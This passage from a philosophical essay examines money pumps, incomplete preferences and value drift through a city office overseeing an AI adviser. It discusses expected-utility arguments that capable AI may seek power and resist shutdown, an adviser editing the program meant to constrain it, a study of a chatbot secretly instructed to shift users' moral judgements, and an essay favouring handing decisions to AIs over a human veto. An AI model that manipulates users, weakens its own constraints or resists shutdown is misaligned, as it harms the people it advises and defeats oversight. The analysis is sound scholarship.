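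Jaffray turns McClennen's idea of cooperation into a procedure that a computer could carry out. He considers people who depart from expected utility theory, the standard theory, which weighs the value of each possible result by its probability. For example, many people would rather bet on a known chance than on an unknown one. Such people may later not want to follow the plan they favoured at the start, and backward induction can then lead them to a dominated plan. A plan is dominated if another available plan does at least as well whatever happens and better in at least one case.

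Each self in Jaffray's model judges the options ahead of it by its own standard, but all the selves want to avoid dominated plans. His procedure for full cooperation works as follows:

1. Give every possible event a positive weight, as if the weights were probabilities. Use ordinary backward induction to find the plan with the highest weighted gain. No other plan dominates it. Repeat this with different weights to find several such plans.
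2. Remove every branch of the tree that belongs to none of these plans.
3. Begin with the last choices. At each node, the self there provisionally selects the continuation it likes best.
4. Move back one node. The self there compares continuations that belong to undominated plans and include a selection already made by a later self. It chooses the one it likes best, and the other later selves change their selections to fit.
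5. Continue in this way to the first node.

The final plan is always undominated. A weaker form of cooperation, which Jaffray calls justifiable choice, uses only the first two steps and then applies backward induction to the remaining branches. This is enough to prevent money pumps. No undominated plan includes paying to return to an earlier position, because someone who refuses to pay has the same opportunities and keeps the fee. But Jaffray gives an example in which justifiable choice still leads to a dominated plan, even though each choice belongs to some undominated plan.

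Full cooperation may require a later self to accept something it likes much less than an available alternative. Jaffray therefore describes a version with limited cooperation, in which a self accepts a continuation only if its value is within a fixed tolerance of that of the best continuation it could secure. This version is more realistic, but it can fail, because every undominated plan may be unacceptable to at least one self.

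A looser version of the idea could help the finance official and the service manager. They end the upfront pump with P3 because the official expects the manager to choose P2, which is more expensive. Suppose the manager, who cares only about speed, will follow any recommendation that lowers the speed score by at most one point. The official can then refuse P3 and recommend waiting for P1. P1 scores 7 on speed and P2 scores 8, so the manager agrees and the office ends with P1.

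Both officials prefer this to P3, but the privacy score falls from 6 to 3 because neither of them cares about privacy. This kind of cooperation protects only interests that somebody represents. It also depends on trust. Jaffray expects a person's selves to cooperate partly because they can't hide their intentions from one another. Officials can hide theirs, so they may need a written agreement.

### When the chooser is an institution or a program

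People can rarely make themselves unable to break a plan, but an institution has more ways to do this. The office could sign a contract, ask the legislature to restrict what data it may collect, or use a program that automatically rejects certain proposals.

Suppose the office installs a program that rejects any policy with a privacy score below 5. In the upfront pump, the program would reject P2 and P1, so the office knows that it will keep P0 if it refuses P3. Since P0 is better than P3 in every respect, the office refuses P3 too, even though the program would have allowed it with its privacy score of 5. The constraint works by removing the later choices that would have made the office lose P0.

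This answers Gustafsson's objection about ability. The program stops the officials from accepting P1, so we don't have to explain how a plan alone could stop them. The program also has no preferences of its own to act against.

McClennen (1993) discusses a related problem for whole societies in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*. Constitutional practices can often benefit everyone if people treat the rules as real constraints on their choices. But the standard theory of rational choice requires them to treat any rule as only a maxim, which leaves them with a second-best outcome. McClennen's solution depends on people being committed to the rules, whereas a program can constrain the office without that commitment, as long as nobody switches it off.

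That condition matters because somebody can usually change a program, renegotiate a contract or repeal a law. Whoever controls the constraint can then deviate from the plan. The AI agents that Moser and colleagues describe propose changes to their own code. If the city's adviser could propose changes to the office's program, it might suggest lowering the privacy limit to 3 as just another improvement. The program gives reliable protection only if the adviser's proposals can't change it.

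An outside constraint doesn't answer the objection about price. The office has to pay to set it up and enforce it, and will lose some good proposals. A privacy limit of 5 would rule out (10, 10, 4), which totals 24. A program that rejected everything would also rule out (7, 7, 7), which is better than P0 in every respect. The office has to accept these drawbacks before the series begins, when it may not know what the adviser will propose. If the office waits until the adviser has offered P3 and an immediate answer is required, it faces the original pump.

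Resolve has an advantage in this respect, because officials who have only made a resolution can still accept (10, 10, 4) when they see it. But they can also accept P1. Richard Holton, whose view Thoma discusses, offers a possible compromise. He thinks that people resist temptation by being in the habit of not reconsidering their resolutions. An office could adopt a similar practice by reviewing its plan only once a year. A good proposal might then have to wait up to a year, and the adviser could try P1 again at each review. But the officials would not have to defend the plan every time a tempting offer arrived.

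## Steps that are neither better nor worse, and rules that remember refused options

A plan to keep P0 is hard to defend when it requires the city office to refuse a policy it prefers. But an adviser will also propose policies that the office neither prefers to its present one nor likes less, and that it wouldn't call exactly as good. The office can refuse or accept these without going against its preferences, so it could end up worse off in another way, by accepting them.

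Suppose the office has dropped its "most criteria" rule and adds up the scores instead, but its officials can't settle how much privacy matters. They agree that a point of privacy is worth at least one point of speed or cost and at most three, and they see no reason to pick a figure in between. The office therefore prefers one policy to another only if the first has a higher total at every weight in this range. In the table, A is the present policy, P0, and each minus sign means the policy is one point worse on cost.

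| Policy | Speed | Cost | Privacy | Total if privacy counts once | Total if privacy counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 30 |
| A− | 6 | 5 | 6 | 17 | 29 |
| A−− | 6 | 4 | 6 | 16 | 28 |
| B | 10 | 7 | 3 | 20 | 26 |
| B− | 10 | 6 | 3 | 19 | 25 |

B has the higher total if privacy counts once, and A has the higher total if privacy counts triple, so the office prefers neither. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The office's preferences are incomplete because it is not indifferent between A and B either. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls a pair like this a preferential gap.

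A small change to one option distinguishes a gap in the office's ranking from indifference. If the office were indifferent between A and B, making A slightly worse (A−) would tip the choice to B. But A− still beats B if privacy counts triple, so the office can't rank those two either. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) applies this test to Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. Being able to contribute a little more to the fight wouldn't settle his choice.

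Gustafsson counts preferences as complete if the person would rank any two options after comparing them, so a comparison that nobody has made yet doesn't by itself count as a gap. The office has a gap because it has compared A and B carefully and still can't rank them.

Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, find that the small-improvement test is one of three related arguments for incompleteness, and that none of them necessarily reveals a problem for rational choice. If the office chooses only once between A and B, it can take either, but problems arise when it makes a second choice.

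### A loss in two steps

The adviser offers to replace A with B. The office can't rank them, so it has no objection and accepts. The adviser then offers to replace B with A−. The office can't rank B and A− either, so it accepts again and ends up with its original procedure at a higher cost.

The adviser can continue with B−, then A−−, and so on. After twelve steps, the office has gone from (6,6,6) to (6,0,6), although it never accepted a policy it liked less than the one before. Its preferences contain no cycle, because if one policy beats a second at every weight, and the second beats a third at every weight, then the first also beats the third.

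The office can avoid this loss. It could keep B after the first swap, and an exploiter would then gain nothing. But the loss can still happen by chance if an adviser keeps proposing changes. If the office tosses a coin whenever it can't rank two policies, and the adviser repeats every refused offer, the twelve steps take about 24 offers on average.

### The memory rule

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley proposes a rule against choosing any option that you like strictly less than one you turned down earlier. When the office swaps A for B, it turns down A. It likes A− strictly less than A, so the rule forbids swapping B for A−, and the office keeps B. The office could also have kept A from the start, so the rule excludes only A−, the outcome that is a pure loss.

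Turning down A− doesn't go against any preference, because the office doesn't prefer A− to B. Thornley shows that the rule never requires the chooser to go against a preference if strict preferences are transitive and the chooser knows the coming offers and uses backward induction. Suppose the rule forbade one option because it was worse than A, and so required another that the chooser liked even less. By transitivity, both would be worse than A, so a chooser who looked ahead would have taken A while it was available.

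An overseer who can always keep the present state doesn't need to know the offers in advance. Suppose the office has given up A for B, and the rule forbids a new policy, C, because it is worse than A. If the office preferred C to B, then A would be better than C and C better than B, so A would be better than B and the office wouldn't have given it up.

The guarantee can fail if the present policy lapses. If a court strikes down B and only A− and A−− remain, the rule forbids both because they are worse than A. The office then needs a fallback, and the obvious one is to take A−.

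The office could avoid the two-step loss in simpler ways. For example, it could keep whatever it has unless the alternative is clearly better, as Handfield's imaginary subject did. It would then refuse B, and the series would end at once. But it would also refuse every proposal that involved a real trade-off, such as a much faster procedure with less privacy.

Comparing each offer with the starting point would also catch A−, which is worse than A, but it can miss later losses. Suppose the office first improves its cost score and reaches (6,8,6). It then accepts (10,9,3), which it can't rank against (6,8,6), and the adviser next offers (6,7,6). This offer is better than the starting point but worse than the (6,8,6) that the office turned down. The memory rule forbids it, provided the office has recorded every policy it turned down, not only the first.

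### Petersen's results

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops a formal rule of this kind, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. Roughly speaking, the chooser compares the plans still available and discards any that leads to a worse outcome than another. If several remain, the chooser uses memory to help break the tie, avoiding any plan worse than one available earlier. Because memory only breaks ties, the rule never requires a choice against a preference.

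Petersen proves that someone who follows this rule never ends up with an outcome worse than another they could have planned to reach. The proof requires that the person's preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it. The proof also covers chance events, and for people who use backward induction, it holds even when the probability of an event depends on what they plan to do afterwards.

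Petersen's rule prevents both losses and missed gains, which a rule that only looks back at refused options can't do. Suppose the office has A and knows that the adviser will offer B and then, if the office accepts B, (6,7,6). If the office keeps A, it hasn't taken anything worse than an option it refused earlier, but it misses (6,7,6), which is better than A at any weight. Petersen's rule excludes keeping A because another available plan leads to that better policy. The office must accept B, and may then keep B or move to (6,7,6).

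This planning requires the office to know about the later offer. For choosers who discover their options along the way, Petersen extends the rule to forbid anything worse than an option they knew they could have had. They may still learn too late that a choice they turned down would have led to a better option, but complete preferences wouldn't have prevented that.

### Gustafsson's case for complete preferences

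In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson argues that the first swap is to blame for the two-step loss. Accepting both swaps is irrational, he says, because the office knowingly ends up with A− when it could have kept A. If a series of choices is irrational but the beliefs and preferences behind it are not, at least one of the choices must be irrational. The swap of B for A− can't be the irrational one, because A is no longer available by then and the office doesn't prefer B to A−. So the swap of A for B must be irrational. The rationality of a choice can't depend on what actually happens later, so that swap is irrational even if the office goes on to keep B.

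This leads to a principle of precaution. The office shouldn't enter a situation in which it might rationally choose something worse than what it has now, unless it might also end up with something better. The principle blocks the two-step loss, but Gustafsson uses it to build another pump. The adviser offers A−, then A−−, then B, then B−, and leaves as soon as the office accepts. An office that refuses everything keeps A. Working backwards gives this result:

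1. At the last offer, the office would choose between B− and A. It can't rank them, so it might take either.
2. When the adviser offers B, refusing might therefore lead to B−, which is worse than B, and can't lead to anything better than B. The office would take B.
3. When the adviser offers A−−, the choice is between A−− now and B next. The office can't rank them, so it might take either.
4. At the start, refusing A− might therefore lead to A−−, which is worse, and can't lead to anything better than A−. The office takes A−.

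The office pays for A although it could have kept A for free, and this time precaution requires it to take that loss. With enough rounds, the initial payment can become ruinous. Gustafsson concludes that rational preferences have no gaps.

The memory rule blocks this pump. An office that has turned down B can't then take B−, so it would keep A at the last offer. The rule also stops an office that has turned down A− from taking A−−. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to A or B. A is better than A−, and B isn't worse than A−, so the office refuses and pays nothing.

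Gustafsson calls this kind of defence the conservative approach, which means following an adopted plan unless one prefers to depart from it. It is the mildest form of resoluteness he surveys, and he accepts that it never requires choosing against a preference. He also accepts that his argument would fail if rationality required this approach, but he objects that departing from the plan wouldn't be irrational. At the last offer, the office has A and could take B−. It had planned to avoid ending with B− because it could have had B instead. That reason no longer applies because B is gone, and the lost chance is a sunk cost.

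This is a fair objection to the claim that everyone must follow the memory rule, but it is much weaker against an office that has adopted the rule and expects to follow it. Such an office knows that it won't take B−, so it doesn't need precaution. Gustafsson replies that his argument for precaution doesn't depend on what the office expects. That makes precaution difficult to accept, because it implies that the office may swap A for B if no further offers are coming, but not if someone will later offer A−, even if the office is certain to refuse.

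One could also reject the premise that an irrational series of choices must contain an irrational choice. In Tenenbaum and Raffman's example, a writer takes so many hours off that the book is never finished. The writer is irrational over the whole period, though no particular hour off is a mistake. Gustafsson thinks a requirement on whole series would be useless because people can only act at particular moments. But an office that keeps a written record of refused policies can consult it at the moment of choice to see which offer to decline.

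### What this implies about AI agents

Thornley uses the memory rule against a common argument about advanced AI. According to this argument, theorems show that agents will pursue dominated strategies unless they act as if maximizing expected utility. Capable agents will avoid these strategies, so they will act like expected-utility maximizers, which may make them likely to seek power and resist shutdown.

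Thornley replies that no such theorem exists. The best-known candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is that an agent acts like an expected-utility maximizer if and only if its preferences meet four conditions, one of which is completeness. That theorem doesn't cover losses. Another, the complete class theorem, is about dominated strategies, but it assumes completeness. Money-pump arguments are meant to fill this gap, but they work against incomplete preferences only if the agent doesn't follow something like the memory rule. A capable agent would have good reason to follow it, because it prevents losses without overriding any preference.

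This shows that agents can avoid losses without having complete preferences, but not that capable agents will have incomplete ones. It also doesn't undermine the argument against cycles, because Gustafsson's version doesn't rely on completeness.

Thornley argues that an agent forced to choose between two options may neither prefer one nor be indifferent, and that its behaviour can reveal this. In Thornley's example, an agent chooses between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If adding a dollar to the egg doesn't settle the choice, the agent wasn't indifferent.

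A more serious worry is that the memory rule could gradually make an agent behave as if its preferences were complete. After giving up A, the office will always keep B over A−, just as if it preferred B. Petersen proves that the rule always leaves a choice open, however many choices came before, if the agent can't rank the available options and knows of nothing better than any of them. Petersen also shows that if options fall into separate families, with every option comparable to all those in its own family and none outside it, at least one option from each family stays open in this way. The office's policies don't divide like this, because the office can rank both A and B above (6,0,6) but can't rank A against B.

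A commenter on Petersen's article objected that an agent could choose one plan at the start and then act as if it had complete preferences that favoured this plan. This matters because Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to design AI agents that don't resist being shut down. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay and water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally have gone to the water. The comparison supports the claim that the mule's preferences are incomplete, but it is less reassuring to an overseer who has to deal with what the agent does once it has chosen a plan.

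Many current AI agents can't recognize such gaps, according to Wang. One common design combines all objectives into a single weighted score, so it either ranks any two options or treats them as equal. An adviser that gives privacy a weight of one would tell the office that B is better than A, while one that gives it a weight of three would tell the office that A is better. Another design lists all the options that can't be improved in one respect without a loss in another. The list would include both A and B, but also pairs that people find easy to rank. Training on human choices doesn't solve the problem, because the record of a choice doesn't show whether the person preferred the option or picked it arbitrarily.

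Wang suggests giving an agent several scoring models with slightly different weights and letting it express a preference only when they all agree. The office compares its policies this way. Wang hasn't tested the idea, and running several models would probably be slower and more expensive.

An agent that recognizes that neither option is better can hand the choice to a person, pick arbitrarily, or revise its own objectives to settle it. Handing over every hard choice would defeat the purpose of a self-driving car, but a city office can usually wait for a person to decide. Picking arbitrarily takes little effort and is often harmless, but an agent that does it repeatedly needs to remember which options it has refused. Wang doubts that current systems can revise their objectives as people do, and warns that letting them do so could lead them away from human goals.

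Wang's argument concerns agents that make their own decisions. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, considers advisers and warns that they may present a hard choice as an easy one. If the adviser reports that B is simply better, the officials may not realize that they could decide for themselves how much privacy matters. Villiger proposes that advisers flag cases in which the values differ in kind, neither dominates, and the data fit several explanations equally well. An overseer could also use such a flag to decide when to consult its record of refused options.

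### When every step is preferred

The memory rule is so undemanding because it decides only what preferences leave open. Under its old rule, however, the office preferred P1 to P0, P2 to P1, and P3 to P2. Once it has given up P0 for P1, the memory rule forbids P2, because P0 beats P2. If the office follows its preference for P2 over P1 anyway, the chain continues to P3. If it follows the memory rule, it chooses against that preference, and Gustafsson's objections to doing so apply. As he points out, the conservative approach does not help against the upfront pump.

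The rule also blocks nothing when the scores keep rising while something unscored gets worse, because the office never accepts a policy that looks worse than one it turned down.

The guarantee also fails if preferences change. Suppose the officials decide to count privacy once, so they prefer B to A and accept it. Years later, their successors count privacy triple and prefer A− to B, by 29 to 26. Each step is a strict improvement by the standards of its time, and together they lead to a soured version of the original policy. The memory rule would forbid the second step, but the successors would then have to keep B, which they like less, because of an option they can no longer have.

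## Chains that change the values by which they are judged

The city office's successors counted privacy differently for reasons unrelated to the policy they inherited. But in some chains, an accepted step itself changes the values the overseer uses to judge the next one.

Scott Alexander's LessWrong post *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* argues that a policy can start a real slippery slope if, besides its direct effects, it reduces people's willingness or ability to oppose later policies.

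### Gandhi and the pills

Alexander's main example is a thought experiment about Mahatma Gandhi. Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses, because he is a pacifist and knows that people would die. The person then offers him $1 million to take a pill that makes him only 1 percent less reluctant to kill. A man with 99 percent of Gandhi's reluctance is unlikely to hurt anyone, and the money could save lives, so Gandhi accepts. After each pill, he gets the same offer again.

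Suppose Gandhi decides that he needs at least 95 percent of his original reluctance to kill to be sure of keeping to his ideals, so he plans to take five pills and stop. But when he decides about the sixth pill, he has only 95 percent of that reluctance. He still doesn't want to become a murderer, but 90 percent now seems acceptable. If he accepts another five-point drop each time he reconsiders, he will eventually take 100 pills and have $100 million and no reluctance to kill.

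The self-torturer, whose preferences stay fixed, would gladly pay to return from the highest setting to zero. Gandhi at the end of his chain may have no such regret, so asking him whether he is satisfied wouldn't reveal that anything had gone wrong.

Each Gandhi makes a naive choice, because he doesn't ask whether his successor will keep to the plan. Foresight would help. Suppose every Gandhi wants as much money as he can get without ending up more than five points below his present level, and can predict what his successors will do. A Gandhi at 5 percent or less would take all the remaining pills. A Gandhi at 6 percent would refuse, because one more pill would lead to zero, six points down. Anyone between 7 and 11 percent could therefore safely go down to 6, and someone at 12 would refuse. The same reasoning makes every multiple of six a stopping point, so the original Gandhi would take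 four pills and stop at 96 percent.

His plan to stop at 95 still fails, because a Gandhi at 95 would go on to 90. Stopping at 96 also depends on accurate predictions. If the Gandhi at 96 wrongly expects to stop after one more pill, he too ends up at 90.

Alexander proposes fixing a boundary in advance at a Schelling point, an arbitrary point that people treat as a special dividing line. Gandhi could swear an oath to take only five pills. If he doesn't trust himself to keep it, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if he took a sixth. He could then safely earn $5 million, which he would forgo by refusing the first pill.

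The possessions Gandhi stakes must still matter to him after five pills. If the friend threatened to destroy only his writings on non-violence, the threat would weaken as his pacifism did. The possessions must also be worth more to him than the money he could earn by taking more pills. The original Gandhi has to act first, because the Gandhi at 95 percent would want to use the same method to protect a boundary at 90 percent.

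An obvious boundary can also change what people think they are choosing between, much as in Bratman's argument about the self-torturer. In Alexander's example, someone is playing a computer game the night before work, and ten more minutes of play always seems better than stopping. If the player decided beforehand to stop at midnight, the alternative to stopping then is probably to play all night, because no later time stands out.

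If the overseer is a group, a step can also change who judges the later steps. Alexander imagines a country where 49 percent of people are atheists who hate religion and 51 religions have 1 percent each. A Zoroastrian who dislikes Taoists doesn't object when the government bans them, and then accepts bans on Sikhs and Jains. The remaining believers are only 48 percent of the population, so the atheists can now ban Zoroastrianism too. The Zoroastrian's values haven't changed, but former allies no longer have a reason to help. The religions would have done better to agree at the start to defend one another.

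The boundary can sometimes come after the first step. Alexander notes that parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years without much controversy, and suggests that a well-established exception to free speech can itself become a stable boundary.

In the discussion of *Schelling Fences versus Marginal Thinking* (2019), a commenter objects that such boundaries protect the behaviour that people's present values favour, but not the values themselves. If the values change anyway, the boundary only hurts the person they become. The post's author replies that keeping to a rule strengthens the values behind it, as practising a virtue does. Gandhi's boundary mostly avoids the objection because it forbids the pills that cause the change. If a rule instead let him take every pill but forbade him to kill, he would become willing to murder and only the rule would stop him.

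Conversation can change moral judgements. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate the immorality of acts, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative, on a nine-point scale. The participants then discussed four cases with a neutral chatbot and four with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, which argued for leniency if the first rating was above five and for strictness if it was below.

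Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average rating in the leniency cases fell from 7.5 before the conversation to 7.0 right after it and 6.8 at the follow-up. In the strictness cases, which involved 26 people, it rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. The neutral conversations made no significant difference.

The sample was small and young. Extreme ratings also tend to drift towards the middle, which would look much like persuasion here, although Teng and colleagues report that their checks ruled this out. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so the researchers infer that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them. That is weak evidence, since people can like someone they know is trying to persuade them. Even so, an overseer that discusses proposals with a persuasive adviser would be wise to write down its standards first.

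### Armstrong's seven selves

Gandhi accepts a loss of pacifism for the sake of money. In the sequence that Armstrong described in 2013, the person actually wants each change. Armstrong was criticizing coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal that AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wished to be. He imagined an AI applying it to his own wish to be more altruistic:

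1. Armstrong 1 wants to value other people more.
2. Armstrong 2 makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans and starts to care more about animals.
3. Armstrong 3 sees no reason to value humans above animals and decides to care equally about all sentient creatures.
4. Armstrong 4 finds the boundary of sentience unclear and arbitrary, so he extends his concern to all living things.
5. Armstrong 5 finds the boundary of life unclear too, because of cases such as viruses. He decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty.
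6. Armstrong 6 reflects that anything may be beautiful to someone, so he makes himself value everything.
7. Armstrong 7 is distressed that animals eat each other and destroy valuable rocks. He decides to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in a world where nothing changes.

Armstrong claims only that reflection could end like this, not that it inevitably would. He would trust the person he wants to be to do the right things, but he wouldn't trust that person to want to become the right person in turn, especially several steps later. So he wants his initial values to prevail if there is a large conflict.

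An imaginary objector replies that Armstrong would reach Armstrong 7's values by a path he wanted to follow. Armstrong answers that he has to change the path now that he knows where it leads. He also argues that having developed from his own values doesn't count in favor of Armstrong 7's, because torture could make him accept any values.

Some commenters thought the steps were bad reasoning. An unclear boundary between sentient and other living things doesn't make all living things equally sentient, and "value everything worthwhile" is circular. If each self were more intelligent than the last, Armstrong 5 should notice such mistakes. This is a good criticism of the example, but it doesn't show that better reasoning would always lead to values the first self could accept.

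Commenters also suggested several safeguards, including a simulated debate between the first self and the last. If Armstrong 7 can't persuade Armstrong 1, the AI doesn't adopt Armstrong 7's values. If Armstrong 1 accepts the case for Armstrong 4 but not for any later self, the AI stops at Armstrong 4. In a similar proposal, the first self must approve each new self before the next revision begins.

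Another commenter asked whether hypnosis or clever manipulation would count as persuasion. The proposer ruled out any method that the other side would consider unfair if it knew all the facts. But the AI would have to choose which facts were morally relevant, and an AI that could do that reliably would have solved much of the original problem.

A different proposal treats a change of values as an action. The AI must judge that change, and every later change it is likely to cause, by the person's present values. This is backward induction applied to values, so it works only if the AI can predict the whole sequence. If becoming Armstrong 2 leads to Armstrong 7, whose values Armstrong 1 would reject, Armstrong 1 shouldn't take the first step, however attractive Armstrong 2 looks.

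The same commenter suggested capping the number of revisions at two or three and letting the revised self change the cap later. With a cap of two, Armstrong would end up as Armstrong 3, who cares equally about all sentient creatures. The cap doesn't limit the size of each revision, so even one could be enormous. Letting the revised self raise the cap also recreates Gandhi's problem, because Armstrong 3 would use his own values to decide whether to continue.

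### The case against giving the first self a veto

These safeguards can block moral progress. The commenter who suggested judging a change together with its consequences pointed out that a committed racist would never accept a version of himself without the racism, even if he would lose it by gaining knowledge and becoming less biased. Another commenter imagined an eighteenth-century white man who opposes rights for black people because the same reasons would lead to rights for women. The man predicts the chain correctly, compares its end with his starting values and rejects all of it.

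A third commenter imagined children who learn that they will grow up to care more about work and less about play. By their present values, growing up looks like something to prevent. Someone replied that adults often worry about jobs and bills only because they have to, so adult priorities aren't always wiser. Still, few people would let a child decide never to grow up.

The first self may also be a poor judge because it hasn't yet heard the arguments. One commenter thought that Armstrong 1 should have no vote on the final values until he had gone through all the reasoning. His own values might imply conclusions he would find even more absurd if he understood them. But waiting until then would remove the protection against persuasion, since going through the reasoning is part of what changes him.

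A racist who supports discrimination because of a false belief about another group may change his mind when he learns the truth, without changing his basic values. It is less clear what would happen if he simply wanted the group to suffer. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026) argues that most people, including most brutal leaders, would choose a flourishing world if they had enough knowledge, wisdom and security. On this view, much political cruelty comes from what leaders have to do to stay in power.

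A commenter replied that cruelty may be part of many people's basic values, and that religious zealots might still want sinners to suffer after they stopped believing God requires it. Nobody has tested either prediction, because there is no way yet to put a person through such a process. An overseer therefore can't assume that more reflection will remove bad values, or that it will leave them in place.

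*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) makes a broader case against preserving present values. Past societies accepted practices such as torture and systematic discrimination, so it would be suspicious if ours were the first to have avoided serious moral error. If any of those societies had locked in its values, its errors would have become permanent. The essay gives the suffering of wild animals and future digital minds as examples of what people today may be neglecting.

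The essay also argues that over very long periods, values either stay roughly the same, which requires locking them in, or change. If they will change anyway, that is no special objection to letting AIs revise them. Without guidance, the values that survive may just be the ones that spread best. Bentham's Bulldog therefore recommends eventually giving most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect carefully on moral arguments and change their priorities in response.

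Human approval wouldn't be an adequate check, according to the essay. People have already made many of the moral changes they found easy to accept, so the remaining corrections are likely to be the ones they resist most. A human veto over much wiser AIs would be like a beginner's veto over a chess champion's moves. This is a serious problem for starting-point comparisons, because the overseer would be most likely to block the changes it most needed. But people would also resist the values of Armstrong 7, so their resistance doesn't distinguish needed corrections from value drift.

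The dilemma is weaker against a temporary commitment. An office that refuses to lower its privacy standards for five years can still change them afterwards. Bentham's Bulldog also wants people to refuse some early steps. Before any handover, the AIs should have shown that they are aligned, good at philosophy, coherent and willing to keep revising their values, and they should have made good decisions when less was at stake. If the handover comes early, people should ideally have a legal way to take control back.

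Bentham's Bulldog agrees that handing power to an AI after arbitrary reflection could be disastrous. The essay proposes verifying that AIs are good at philosophy, then asking them whether objective moral truths exist. If so, the AIs should follow them. If not, they should seek a reasonable compromise among human values. But someone has to decide what counts as good philosophy. Surveying philosophers, as the essay suggests, would test AIs by present standards, which may contain some of the errors the AIs are supposed to correct.

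### Which revised self has authority

One common view of value holds that what is good for a person to pursue is whatever they would value after an ideal process of reflection. This view tries to avoid relying on either present opinions or objective moral truths, and it explains how people can be wrong about their own values. For example, someone who supports a cause only to impress a friend might lose interest once they understand their motive.

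It is hard to say which process is ideal. A computer program might have its goal written in one place, so a programmer could improve its knowledge without changing the goal. People's goals are not separate in this way, because their desires, habits and principles conflict, and reflection has to settle those conflicts as well as find better means to fixed ends.

Giving the person all the relevant facts isn't enough, because facts alone don't determine how to weigh fairness against loyalty. The order of experiences may matter too. A person might become devout after a year in a monastery or ambitious after a year at a bank, and be glad of the change in either case. If the first year also affected how she responded to the second, having the same experiences in a different order could leave her with different values.

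If the person chooses the process of reflection by her present values, she may be unsure how she wants to reflect, and the method she prefers may be mistaken. Choosing by her ideal values is circular, because she needs the process to find out what they are.

Asking whether the revised self approves of the process doesn't help much. A successful brainwasher could make the victim grateful for the brainwashing, and Armstrong 7 would presumably approve of the steps that produced him. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) includes a test of this kind, called reflective endorsement, which measures how far people support the path they have taken, judged by their preferences at the end of a fixed period. It can detect a choice that people come to regret, but not a change that removes their capacity for regret. *Constructive Alignment* notes that one could instead require support over a longer period, which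 would help if some of the judgements came from before the change.

Another approach considers the values of every self in the chain and gives none of them the final say. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* discusses decisions that may change what a person values, such as whether to adopt a child, and treats the person as a collective of selves with different values. This approach takes the original Gandhi's pacifism into account without ignoring what later Gandhis want. But someone has to decide how much each self counts. If they all count equally, the later selves in a long chain can outweigh the first simply because there are more of them.

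An overseer therefore makes a moral choice when it decides which revised self to trust. It doesn't have to treat every candidate equally. Reasonable ways of reflecting may lead to different views about art or animals, but nearly all lead to rejecting indifference to murder. An overseer could base its firmest boundaries on such agreement and leave other questions open.

### Telling growth from drift

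Researchers have proposed several ways to tell moral growth from drift, but *The Specification Trap* (2025) still lists how to do so among the questions it cannot answer. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that people's moral preferences can shift over time, and it argues that AI systems should follow some shifts and ignore others. For example, it suggests giving more weight to preferences people formed after considering all the information in front of them.

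Some criteria concern how a change happens. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in human values nor prevent legitimate ones. One sign of legitimacy is that people direct the process themselves and can slow, stop or reverse it. Gandhi chooses every pill, so he seems to meet the first condition. But each pill makes him less inclined to stop, and he cannot reverse the effect. Armstrong also directs his own changes, and only his new values prevent him from turning back. The criterion therefore gives a clear reason to worry about the pills but a much weaker one to worry about Armstrong's sequence.

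*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, counts a change as genuine learning if the person reflects on the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that it represents their own values. It also accepts changes that follow from correcting a factual mistake. Gandhi's pills fail both tests, because they lower his reluctance without giving him a reason or a new fact. Armstrong's selves reflect, and each feels that his values are his own, so all seven could pass. The feeling of authenticity is also easy to produce in people who don't notice they are being influenced, as Teng and colleagues believe happened in their experiment.

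Other criteria depend on the reasons for a change. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that a ranking of preferences doesn't record why anyone holds them, so a society's rejection of slavery looks like an arbitrary change of taste. They propose richer descriptions of values, in which a new value can count as an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in the old one.

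*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) draws a similar distinction between gains in wisdom and shifts in focus. People gain wisdom when they clarify what already mattered to them or balance it with something else important. Their focus shifts when something fundamentally different comes to matter. In a trial, a chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about their values on divisive questions such as abortion advice, and the participants then judged which of two values was wiser in a given situation. About 89 percent thought the resulting map of values was fair, even if others hadn't judged their own value the wisest. This shows that people can accept the procedure, but it doesn't show that the values they call wiser are better.

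These criteria handle the racist and the child better than a veto does. Giving up racism can correct false beliefs and a failure to consider other people's suffering, even if the racist refuses to admit it. Growing up can teach a child about needs the child had overlooked. Gandhi's pills correct nothing, so if he accepted only changes that counted as growth, he would have to refuse the first one. He might still take it as a trade, since the money could save lives, but he should then count the lost pacifism against the trade.

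The results for Armstrong are mixed. Concern for animals plausibly corrects an omission in a view that considered only humans. By the fifth step, he has moved from caring about creatures to caring about objects, which looks like a shift in focus. By the seventh, he is willing to destroy everyone he originally wanted to help. The fourth step is harder to classify because someone who thinks plants have interests may see it as a correction, while someone who thinks only sentient creatures can benefit from altruism will see it as the first mistake.

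The method of Klingefjord and colleagues also compares only two values at a time, so people might judge each of Armstrong's selves wiser than the one before and still prefer the first to the last. An overseer using this method should also ask people to compare stages that are far apart, and should choose the judges before the revisions begin.

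## Steps that score better while the real result gets worse

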